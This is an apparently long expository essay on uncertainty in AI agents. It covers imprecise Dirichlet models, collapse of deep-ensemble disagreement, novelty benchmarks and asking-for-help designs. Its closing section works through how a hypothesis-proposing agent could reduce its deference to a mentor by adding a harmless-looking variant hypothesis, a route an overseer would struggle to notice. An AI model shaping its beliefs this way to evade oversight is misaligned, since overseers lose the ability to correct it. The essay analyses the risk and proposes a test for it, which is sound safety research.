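Before the first draw, the imprecise Dirichlet model's probability for each colour ranges from 0 to 1. Bernard's *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2006) quotes Walley's example of six draws: blue, green, blue, blue, green, red. The figures below use s = 2 and compare the model with a single prior that treats all proportions of k listed colours as equally likely. Under that prior, a colour drawn m times in n draws has probability (m + 1)/(n + k) of coming next.

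| Method | Next marble is red | Next marble is a colour not yet drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, 3 colours listed | 22% | 0% |
| Uniform prior, 10 colours listed | 12.5% | 44% |
| Uniform prior, 100 colours listed | 2% | 92% |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, any list | 12.5% to 37.5% | 0% to 25% |

An agent with the uniform prior could therefore change its forecasts drastically by thinking of more colours, without drawing another marble. In Walley's model, thinking of a new colour neither widens nor narrows the set of priors, because the set already allowed for unforeseen colours. Suppose that after 100 draws someone suggests that the bag might contain purple marbles. Purple gets a range of 0 to 2/102, or about 2 per cent, which the agent already gave to "some colour not yet drawn". The ranges for the familiar colours stay the same.

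Naming an unseen outcome can still change what the agent does, even without widening its probabilities. Suppose each draw earns one unit, and the agent learns that it would lose 100 units by drawing a purple marble. With purple at 2 per cent, the worst-case value of another draw falls from 1 to about −1, so the agent stops drawing. It would continue only if it had already made more than 200 draws without a purple marble.

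The model's upper bound on the probability of something new can also be much too low. With s at 2, the bound for a new colour after 100 draws is 2 per cent, whether those draws produced one colour or fifty. In the earlier example of 20 kinds in 100 observations, the Good–Turing estimate could be 11 per cent, and the bound would reach that only if s were above 12. Coolen and Augustin, in *Learning from multinomial data*, offer an alternative that makes no assumption about the number of categories and distinguishes a new category that someone has described from one that nobody has.

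When a purple marble first appears, the agent can ask questions about purple marbles, such as whether they float. It has no observations on this, so the same model gives a range of 0 to 1, however narrow its ranges for the other colours have become. The width of the range shrinks to 0.17 after the agent has put ten purple marbles in water, and to 0.02 after a hundred.

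## Whether learned models disagree about novel situations

Most of the agents described so far are idealised. They keep an explicit list of hypotheses and can calculate what each one predicts. A neural network is instead a single function, sometimes with billions of adjustable weights, and training produces one set of values for them. To get several world models, engineers usually train the same network several times and treat the trained networks as rival hypotheses.

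### Why trained copies should disagree about unfamiliar inputs

Networks trained this way form a deep ensemble, a method that Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each member starts from different random weights and usually sees the training examples in a different order. The ensemble's forecast is the plain average of its members' forecasts, and researchers often measure its disagreement by mutual information, the same measure used for the lamp's two models.

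Training pushes every model in an ensemble towards the right answers on the training examples, so the models tend to agree about similar inputs. Training constrains their answers less on other inputs, where models with different initial weights can give different answers. Similarly, two smooth curves through the same four points can be far apart between and beyond those points.

But the method never compares a new input with the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers neural networks used in place of engineering simulations, warns that an ensemble will show little uncertainty if its members' solutions are highly correlated, even if their shared prediction is wrong. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for reinforcement learners, likewise treats disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge, not as a complete detector of anomalies.

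To test an ensemble, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and rank them by how much the ensemble's models disagree about them. They often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar input ranks above a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

In some studies, learned models disagree more about novel inputs, as expected. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), the mutual information of independently trained image classifiers, a measure of their disagreement, rises from 0.023 on clean images to 0.263 with medium blur and 0.288 with heavy blur. In *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) trained six networks to compress and reconstruct simulated fluid flows. The ensemble's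 AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs was 0.952 for a distant part of the flow it had trained on, and 1.000 for a different kind of flow and for random noise.

This can easily fail. In the same study, Ebert and colleagues added a second network to each member to predict how the flow would develop, and the three scores fell to 0.541, 0.574 and 0.720. They suspect this happened because they had trained all the second networks with the same first network. Most pairs were therefore mismatched, and a mismatch can make members disagree about familiar flows too.

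### Larger networks disagree less

Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, finds that disagreement can shrink as the members of an ensemble get larger, and calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. The simplest case is an ensemble whose members are ensembles. Suppose the probabilities that single networks give to some event have a variance of 0.04. If each member averages sixteen independent networks, the variance between members is a sixteenth of that, or 0.0025. With enough networks per member, all the members give nearly the same forecast.

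This kind of collapse destroys no information. The mutual information for all the individual networks equals the disagreement between the sub-ensembles plus the average disagreement within them, so making the sub-ensembles larger only moves disagreement from between them to within them. An observer who sees only each sub-ensemble's average misses the disagreement within it.

Kirsch first shows the effect on a curve-fitting problem with four data points, where disagreement falls even far from the data. Kirsch then uses 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and aeroplanes. Kirsch groups the networks in several ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve, and shows them photographs of house numbers. As the groups grow, the disagreement about house numbers shrinks and the AUROC slowly declines. Kirsch notes that this decline, though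 it looks modest, is enough to separate the best detection methods from simple baselines.

Single networks show a similar pattern as they get wider. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks to read handwritten digits, then repeated this with progressively wider layers. Accuracy hardly changed, but disagreement fell on digits, on ambiguous digits and on pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data. The gap in average disagreement between digits and clothing also narrowed, yet the AUROC for telling them apart rose slightly. This was possible because AUROC depends only on which inputs score higher, not on how much higher they score. But in work by Fellaji and Pennerath that Kirsch cites, detection became much worse as similar networks trained on CIFAR-10 got larger.

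For a cautious agent, the level of disagreement can matter as much as the ranking. If the agent treats any disagreement above a fixed threshold as a warning, it will get fewer warnings about clothing with wider networks, even though clothing still causes more disagreement than digits. Its designers would have to lower the threshold each time they enlarged the networks.

Kirsch proposes implicit ensembling as the explanation. A wide layer sums the contributions of many units, which may act like small predictors with only their average reaching the output. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. This idea fits a mathematical result that, under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks learn the same function whatever their initial weights.

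If the explanation is right, a wide network should contain parts that disagree. Kirsch searched one wide digit-reading network for ten subsets of its weights that each still read digits well but overlapped as little as possible. The ten subsets disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. However, the search rewarded differences between the subsets, so it may have created some of the disagreement. The uncertainty in the subsets' averaged forecast was also worse at detecting clothing than the original network's uncertainty.

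Kirsch also split four large pretrained vision models by removing the step that averages evidence across image regions, so that each region gives its own prediction. On a harder set of ordinary photographs, disagreement between regions helped identify the images that some of the models would get wrong, but the probabilities were less well calibrated. This experiment tested only the splitting, not whether larger vision models disagree less about unfamiliar things. Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising and says they don't prove that implicit ensembling causes the collapse.

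### Other kinds of network

Disagreement among language models also declines, but slowly. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement by how much better the models' pooled forecast of the next token (a word or part of one) is than their individual forecasts are on average. Across several families of models, disagreement is proportional to the number of parameters raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20. Models ten times as large therefore disagree 17 to 37 per cent less.

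As models get larger, the error they all share falls faster than their disagreement. In the Delphi family, a tenfold increase in size cuts disagreement by 37 per cent and the shared error by about 53 per cent. Disagreement therefore reveals a growing share of what the models still have to learn, although it shrinks in absolute terms. Calculating how fast that share grows requires an estimate of how predictable text is in principle, and that estimate is uncertain.

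After an early phase of training, more data barely changed disagreement among small models trained on individual characters, whereas an ideal Bayesian's models would keep converging. Disagreement was also higher, sometimes several times higher, on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs.

Shared training removes much of this diversity. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had some models share the first part of their training, then trained them separately on the same data in different orders. The later the models separated, the less they disagreed. A formula fitted to the results predicts about 63 per cent less disagreement for models that separate halfway through training than for models trained separately from the start, and about 82 per cent less for models that share the first 90 per cent. When they added small trainable components to a shared model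 instead of retraining all its weights, disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four. An agent whose world models are all variants of one pretrained model may therefore find little disagreement among them, however unfamiliar the situation.

Ensembles of networks that process graphs, such as molecules or road maps, can collapse into making nearly the same predictions even when the networks are not large. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found this in independently trained networks across eight datasets. Ensembles of image classifiers typically give the correct labels about 20 per cent more probability than a single network does. For graph classifiers, the gain was below 1 per cent, and it was no better on data chosen to differ from the training data. When the task was to predict traffic speeds, the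 ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at places in the training data. Vieira and colleagues link the collapse to the way these networks blend each point's information with that of its neighbours, which is another form of averaging inside the network.

High disagreement doesn't prove novelty either. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared methods of estimating uncertainty on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For all twelve methods that allow the comparison, the disagreement score had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 with the score meant to capture ambiguity in the image. Other scores computed from the same predictions often detected distorted photographs better than disagreement did.

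Engineers can also force the members of an ensemble to differ. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026), the members share one frozen network and differ only in their final layer. Constraining the weights of those layers to be orthogonal to one another raises a measure of weight diversity from about 0.04 to more than 0.97. However, members with very different weights can still make the same prediction.

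### Noticing, representing and relearning

CIFAR-10 has no class for house numbers, so Kirsch's networks could only disagree about which wrong label to give them. Their disagreement signalled that the images were unfamiliar, but it didn't give the networks a new category for them. Research on open-world learning treats noticing something new and representing it as separate abilities. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) defines open-world learning as an agent's capacity to keep or regain its performance when something novel enters its environment. It credits SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, with formally distinguishing between detecting novelty, characterising it, and adapting to it.

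Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, show that an agent can notice a change and still fail to deal with it. They gave seven language models tasks that involved typing commands into a computer, then altered the computer so that a strategy that had worked no longer did. For example, a folder the agent needed to write to might become read-only. Every altered task could still be solved. On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent.

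GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often on these tasks, in 80.6 and 80.0 per cent of attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5 per cent of attempts and revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent, compared with 55.3 and 47.1 per cent for Grok-4.20. A judge built on GPT-5.5 assigned these stages, which could favour that model, but GPT-5.5 also succeeded more often. When Singh and colleagues told the agents what had changed, the agents recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost performance on average. The remaining loss came from difficulty acting on a change they already knew about.

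*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in worlds whose rules change without warning. In each of 256 episodes, the agent sees cases described by several numbers and chooses one of four actions. A hidden rule determines the best action, and the agent can invent cases to learn the rule. At some point, one factor in the rule is replaced by another, and the effect of a second factor reverses. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, the best of eight models, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 67.25.

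Two of the eight models did little better than chance even before the change. The other six lost 26.9 points on average in the first batch of cases after it, and by the end of the episode they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. In 36.3 per cent of the episodes that allowed the comparison, the agent described the rule in exactly the same way before and after the change. Agents missed the reversed factor more often than the replaced one, so they had more trouble relearning the effect of a familiar factor than learning that a different one mattered. Forcing them to run more tests raised the average number from 34 to 54, but the average score fell by 2 points.

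Neither benchmark requires a new concept. Language models already know about read-only folders, and Wang and colleagues tell the agent at the start which numbers it will see and what forms the rule can take. Both benchmarks measure performance and a single stated diagnosis or rule, not how an agent divides its belief between rival rules. So when an agent repeats its old rule after a change, we can't tell whether it has doubts about that rule.

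### An agent that learns of new variables

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) presents an agent whose concepts change. In one problem, a robot has to fetch coffee for its owner. Six yes-or-no variables describe its world, including whether it is raining and whether the robot has an umbrella, and the robot can take four actions. At first it knows only one variable, whether its owner has coffee, and one action, moving.

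The robot learns the rest from an expert, who occasionally points out a better action. When the expert recommends different actions in situations that look identical to the robot, the robot infers that it is missing a variable and asks the expert what differs. It also asks for a new variable if no reward function over the variables it knows can explain the rewards it has received. The robot therefore detects gaps in its concepts from these contradictions, without measuring disagreement between its models.

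When the robot learns of a variable Z, it cannot recover Z's past values. It could score hypotheses that involve Z on recent data only and all others on the full record, but hypotheses scored on less data tend to look better. Innes and Lascarides instead discard the old data and build a new prior from the old posterior. A hypothesis here is a set of variables that influence some outcome. If its old posterior was P, the new prior gives it

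(1 − ρ)P without Z and ρP with Z added,

where ρ is 0.1 in the experiments. The odds between old hypotheses stay the same, and Innes and Lascarides compare their problem to Karni and Vierø's reverse Bayesianism.

Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that getting wet depends only on rain, and gives 5 per cent to the hypothesis that location matters too. When it learns about umbrellas, these hypotheses fall to 85.5 and 4.5 per cent, and versions of them that include umbrellas get 9.5 and 0.5 per cent. Its uncertainty about which model is right rises from 0.29 to 0.76 bits. But each version with umbrellas starts with the same forecasts as the original, so this step alone creates no new disagreement about whether the robot will get wet.

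Disagreement does return in another way. The new prior keeps the old forecasts but gives them the weight of at most five imaginary trials, however many real ones the robot has seen. If the robot had estimated a 90 per cent chance from a thousand trials, cutting their weight to five would raise the variance between the possible values of that chance from about 0.00009 to 0.015. Most of this increase comes from forgetting, not from the new concept. The robot doesn't use this disagreement, because it acts on its most probable model and explores by choosing a random action a tenth of the time.

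In both the coffee problem and a factory problem with 774,144 combinations of situation and action, the agent approached the best possible behaviour. It did so faster than a version that returned to its initial beliefs after every discovery. Its success depends on an expert who knows everything relevant and is never wrong. If the expert tolerates larger mistakes, it may never tell the robot that it can pick up an umbrella, because the robot already performs well enough without doing so.

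### Language models that propose hypotheses

In some recent systems, a language model supplies the new ideas. *ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the search for programs that solve open-ended mathematical problems. The system keeps a list of ideas, such as a particular optimisation step, and uses them to predict which of two programs will score higher. It then looks for pairs of programs whose scores differ greatly in ways the current ideas can't explain. A language model reads these programs and proposes an idea that might explain the difference.

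The system checks each new idea against its whole archive and admits it only if enough programs fall on each side and the two sides' scores differ. Unlike the coffee robot, it can do this because it keeps the old programs. An agent with video of old trials could similarly look for an attribute it had not recorded at the time. Chen and colleagues also prove that if two ideas coincide in every program tested, no number of tests can show which one matters. A search that keeps refining its best programs tends to create this problem, because those programs share the same ideas. The system therefore reserves some trials for random exploration.

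*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents EpiCompass, a system that keeps explicit degrees of belief. It is designed for language models that run experiments to discover hidden laws, including altered versions of real physical laws. At each proposal, the model generates four candidate hypotheses and selects one. The system compares that hypothesis with all the evidence so far, and the model then divides its belief among all the hypotheses on record. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, EpiCompass raised the share of physical laws recovered from 46.6 to 60.9 per cent. The share of attempts in which the model recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent.

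The main results for both systems cover the quality of their discoveries. They don't include the spread of belief before and after a proposal, so they don't show whether a new hypothesis restores disagreement. Researchers could measure this in EpiCompass by recording its beliefs and predictions before and after each proposal, since its beliefs sum to 1 and its hypotheses are programs that can predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it. The spread would need careful interpretation, because the language model assigns beliefs by judgement rather than by Bayes' rule. It also proposes hypotheses after seeing the data, which can favour hypotheses that overfit.

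The evidence on whether one language model's proposals differ enough to disagree is only indirect. When Yu and colleagues varied the number of candidates on a chemistry benchmark, accuracy was 74.1 per cent with one or two and 79.0 per cent with four, and it changed little up to sixteen. On the physics problems, the share of attempts that explored too narrow a range of hypotheses fell only from 16.9 to 14.8 per cent. A simpler method that generates four candidates but doesn't track beliefs recovered at most 3.3 percentage points more physical laws than a single line of reasoning, and on the chemistry problems it did worse with two of the three language models. The extra candidates may have been too alike, or the model may have chosen badly among them, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. A direct test would compare the candidates' predictions for an experiment the system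 hasn't run.

Repeated sampling will also probably miss an idea that a language model rarely produces, unless many samples are drawn. If each sample has a 1 per cent chance of containing the right idea, four independent samples will include it about 4 per cent of the time, and sixteen about 15 per cent.

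## Whether renewed disagreement brings back deference

A new hypothesis can make an agent ask for help only through the agent's decision rule. The hope that new ideas will keep a cautious agent deferring to people rests on four steps:

1. The agent will keep meeting hypotheses it had not considered.
2. Some of them will have appreciable weight once the agent has taken its old evidence into account.
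3. Some of those will disagree with the incumbent about something that matters to the agent's next decision.
4. The agent's rule will turn this disagreement into deference.

By Putnam's argument, an agent that runs on a computer can always add another hypothesis. Whether these additions gain weight is less certain, because the agent's beliefs are guaranteed to settle only if the new hypotheses' total weight is finite. New hypotheses that fit the old evidence also tend to disagree with the incumbent only about circumstances that evidence didn't cover. But even if a new hypothesis has weight and disagrees about something important, the agent may not defer. Cohen and Hutter's agent has an explicit rule for deferring, so we can calculate when it does.

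### Two newcomers at a fork in the road

Suppose the agent must go left or right and cares only about its next reward. Under the incumbent model, A, both directions give a reward of 0.9. The agent then gains two new models. Under C1, left gives 0.9 and right gives 0.1, and under C2 the rewards are reversed. The agent thinks its mentor would choose by tossing a coin. It sets β at 0.95, so it consults the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds 95 per cent. As in an example from Cohen and Hutter, it adds a random amount between 0 and 2 to its own worst-case reward before comparing it with the mentor's expected reward.

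| Weight on each newcomer | Models consulted | Best worst-case reward | Probability of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | A | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3% | A and one newcomer | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5% | A, C1 and C2 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 10% | A, C1 and C2 | 0.1 | 0.36 |

When each newcomer has 2 per cent of the weight, A has 96 per cent and the agent consults only A. When each newcomer has 2.5 per cent, A has exactly 95 per cent, which is no longer enough, so the agent also consults one newcomer. The newcomers are tied, so the choice between them is arbitrary. If the agent consults C1, left yields 0.9 under both models and the agent goes left. It now avoids right, which is a kind of caution, but it has no reason to ask for help. It also ignores C2, which has as much weight as C1 and under which left is the mistake.

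When each newcomer reaches 5 per cent, A and one newcomer together hold exactly 95 per cent, so the agent has to consult all three models. Each direction then has a worst case of 0.1. Suppose each newcomer holds 10 per cent. The agent draws A with probability 0.8. Under A the mentor would earn 0.9, which is 0.8 more than the agent's worst case, so the agent defers if the random amount is below 0.8, which has probability 0.4. The agent draws a newcomer with probability 0.2. The mentor would then earn 0.5 on average, so the random amount has to be below 0.4, which has probability 0.2. The total probability of deferring is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36.

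The amount of disagreement poorly predicts how often the agent defers. As each new model's weight rises from 4.9 to 5 per cent, the variance between the models' predictions for left barely changes, from 0.0298 to 0.0304, but the probability of deferring jumps from 0 to 0.38. That probability then falls as the new models gain weight, because the agent more often draws a model under which the mentor would do badly too.

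C1 alone would never make the agent defer, even with 40 per cent of the weight, because the models would agree that left yields 0.9, though they would disagree sharply about what right yields. Under this rule, disagreement leads to deference mainly when it leaves the agent without a policy that does well under every model it consults. A mediocre but safe option is enough to reduce deference. If the agent could also wait, and waiting yielded 0.6 under all three models, the probability of deferring in the last row would fall from 0.36 to 0.12.

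The result also depends on two details of the design of Cohen and Hutter's agent. The agent considers only deterministic policies. If it could randomize, its worst case would be 0.5, and it would defer with probability 0.16. It also draws its model of the world and its model of the mentor separately, so it cannot suppose that the mentor knows which direction is safe. If it could suppose this, it would expect the mentor to earn 0.9 under every model and would defer with probability 0.4.

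Even at 0.36, the agent usually picks a direction itself. If the rewards are certain, a single trip then removes the reason to ask. If left yields 0.9, for example, C2 is false and the remaining models agree on left. Adding the new models therefore gives the mentor about a one-in-three chance of making one decision. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with this random amount the probability of deferring cannot exceed one half unless the agent's best worst case is 0. That would happen if the wrong direction yielded 0 instead of 0.1 and the agent took both new models into account, and it would then always defer. With 3 per cent on each new model, it would still never ask.

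### A lower bar for new hypotheses

An agent could take account of hypotheses with much less weight. The guardrail proposed by Bengio and colleagues ranks theories by posterior weight and has a cut-off, α. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps is its upper bound on the true risk. The bound holds at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

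α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory).

Bengio and colleagues use a share price to explain why the true theory's weight is unlikely to fall far below its prior. If a price never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches twenty times its starting value is at most 5 per cent. When the true theory generates the data, one divided by that theory's weight behaves like such a price, so the chance that the weight ever falls below a twentieth of its prior is also at most 5 per cent. If the prior is 0.001, a guardrail with a cut-off below 0.00005, a twentieth of the prior, has at least a 95 per cent chance of keeping the true theory throughout.

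This guardrail would react to C1 and C2 much sooner than Cohen and Hutter's agent. If each had a weight of only 0.1 per cent, and a payoff of 0.1 counted as harm, the guardrail would reject both directions. But a rejection does not by itself trigger a request for help. In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, the episode ended if the guardrail rejected every action. A designer who wanted deference would have to call in a mentor at that point.

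The experiment also shows the drawback of a low cut-off. The agent chose repeatedly among ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features, without knowing which features raised the reward. It gave equal weight to all 1,024 possibilities, so the true theory had a prior of about 0.001. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with a very low cut-off rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a cut-off close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.

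New hypotheses could make such a guardrail even more restrictive. If a new hypothesis above the cut-off predicts harm from an untried action, the guardrail blocks the action, and the agent never gets the evidence that might show it is safe. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. They also hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, such as people's accounts of what could go wrong. That would suit new ideas, which are seldom complete theories of the world.

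A theory outside the class gets no protection, because its prior is zero and a positive cut-off can't be below a twentieth of that. Once someone formulates the theory, its weight on arrival serves as its prior, and protection can start. But if the starting weights of new theories have to shrink for beliefs to settle, any fixed cut-off will eventually be too high. For a true theory that arrives with 0.01 per cent of the weight, the cut-off would have to be below 0.000005, a tenth of the earlier figure.

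### A guarantee relative to the agent's own beliefs

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, a design for a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals. Its developers would train a "Predictor" to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language, given a fixed set of data. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer, which can trigger a safe fallback.

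The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. To cause the harms it covers, a Predictor would have to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such Predictors are rare at every level of accuracy, and that training does not directly favour them. The theorem's bound multiplies how common they are before training by how much training could concentrate on them. The argument that both quantities are small is informal, and nobody has established that they are small for a specific harm.

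The theorem measures danger by the probabilities in the exact posterior. If the posterior assigns almost no probability to a real hazard, a Predictor that misses the hazard doesn't count as dangerous, even if the hazard harms people. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior adequately accounts for the relevant hazards. They also exclude uncoordinated, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Even for a perfect Predictor, they assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk of a long deployment acceptable.

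In principle, Scientist AI never needs a new hypothesis, because its class contains causal models of any length written in language, mathematics or code, and Bengio and colleagues require at least one of them to be correct. In practice, a trained component called the Explainer generates candidates for the unobserved facts that might matter to a question. If the relevant hazard is never among them, the system has to rely on the Predictor's direct estimate. Bengio and colleagues accept that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare questions. They compare this to an established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach untested conditions.

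The guardrail also depends on an average over hypotheses, so it could miss a disagreement that leaves the average unchanged, like the one between the two finer models of the 90 per cent procedure.

### Asking because a situation is unfamiliar

An agent can also decide when to ask for help without comparing models of the world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) describe such an agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, a standard learning method proposes an action, and the agent finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help. It also asks at random now and then to learn more about how the mentor behaves.

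The agent aims to get through a run of T steps without a catastrophe, nearly as reliably as the mentor would. It never observes how risky its actions were, so it learns only from the mentor's choices. This requires an assumption called local generalization, which says that if two situations are a distance d apart, copying what the mentor did in one adds at most L × d to the risk in the other, where L is a constant.

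Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption is not enough. Their counterexample places situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. The agent can ask the mentor, who always acts safely, but asking about one section reveals nothing about the rest. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent has to guess in at least 90 per cent of the sections and is wrong in about half of those. Each wrong step carries an average risk of one in 40,000, but there are about 450,000 of them, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

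The agent does much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total extra risk over the run and the proportion of steps on which it asks for help then both go to zero as T grows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* contrasts this with Bayesian methods, which need a prior that includes the true world model or a good approximation. The new method instead needs the known class to include the mentor's policy.

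*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that also seek reward and can get permanently stuck. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap on its first step gets no credit for doing its best inside the trap. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average shortfall per step and the proportion of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero.

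They may do so extremely slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the fraction of steps with questions shrinks as T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the length of the run. Halving the bound takes a run 16 times as long if n is 1 and about four million times as long if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the agent can measure distances perfectly, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has such a detector, and disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks is often a weak substitute.

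New hypotheses don't affect this trigger by themselves. If the place at the fork looked unfamiliar, the agent would ask, and otherwise it would go ahead, whatever weight C1 and C2 had. But a new concept can change which situations count as similar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps for any spot over 3 mm, an agent that compares spots only by size will wrongly treat one of 3.1 mm as familiar after asking about one of 3 mm. An agent that learned about the jump could start to treat larger spots as a different kind of case and ask about them again, even if it had only one model of the world and so no disagreement. The theorems don't cover such a change, because they assume one measure of distance for the whole run.

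### When the agent supplies its own hypotheses

Cohen and Hutter's agent gets its hypotheses from its designers, but systems such as EpiCompass generate their own. Such an agent influences how often its models disagree, and therefore how often it asks for help.

This could weaken deference even if the agent does not aim to avoid oversight. Suppose asking takes time and developers train the whole agent to finish as many tasks as possible. Training would then reinforce any way of proposing hypotheses that happened to make the agent ask fewer questions. At the fork, very small differences in what it proposes would be enough to stop it deferring. If it gives each new hypothesis 5 per cent, it defers with probability 0.38. If it proposed C1 but not C2, or gave each of them 4 per cent, it would never defer.

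The agent could also stop deferring by adding a hypothesis that looks harmless. Suppose it proposes a variant of A that makes the same predictions about the fork, and gives this variant a tenth of the total weight. A falls to 81 per cent and each newcomer to 4.5 per cent. A, its variant and one newcomer now hold 95.5 per cent, so the agent no longer consults the other newcomer. The models it still consults agree on a direction. An overseer would find this hard to spot, because proposing variants of a successful theory is normal in research.

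On the other hand, an agent has no incentive to avoid disagreement if neither its planning nor its training rewards it for asking less. Cohen and Hutter's agent evaluates its plans as if it will choose every later action itself, so a plan never looks better because it would lead to fewer questions. In the Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues prohibit any training signal that depends on the consequences of deploying the Predictor's answers. The prohibition also covers choosing between trained versions, so developers could not select the one that had interrupted people least. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a formal version of this requirement is hard to verify from the system's behaviour.

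The rule for consulting hypotheses can also limit the effect of biased proposals. A guardrail with a cut-off of 0.00005 would keep both new hypotheses at 4.5 per cent, so the variant of A would make no difference. The guardrail could not keep C2 if nobody had proposed it, but people or a separate system could add hypotheses. An agent with a fixed class would never consider C1 or C2, so even a biased source of new hypotheses might produce more disagreement than having no source.

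The danger seems greatest when developers train the part of the agent that proposes hypotheses on a score that falls when the agent asks for help. They could test for it by giving an agent the same evidence under two conditions, one where asking lowers its score and one where it doesn't. If the agent proposes fewer dissenting hypotheses when asking lowers its score, or gives them less weight, then the penalty is influencing what it believes.
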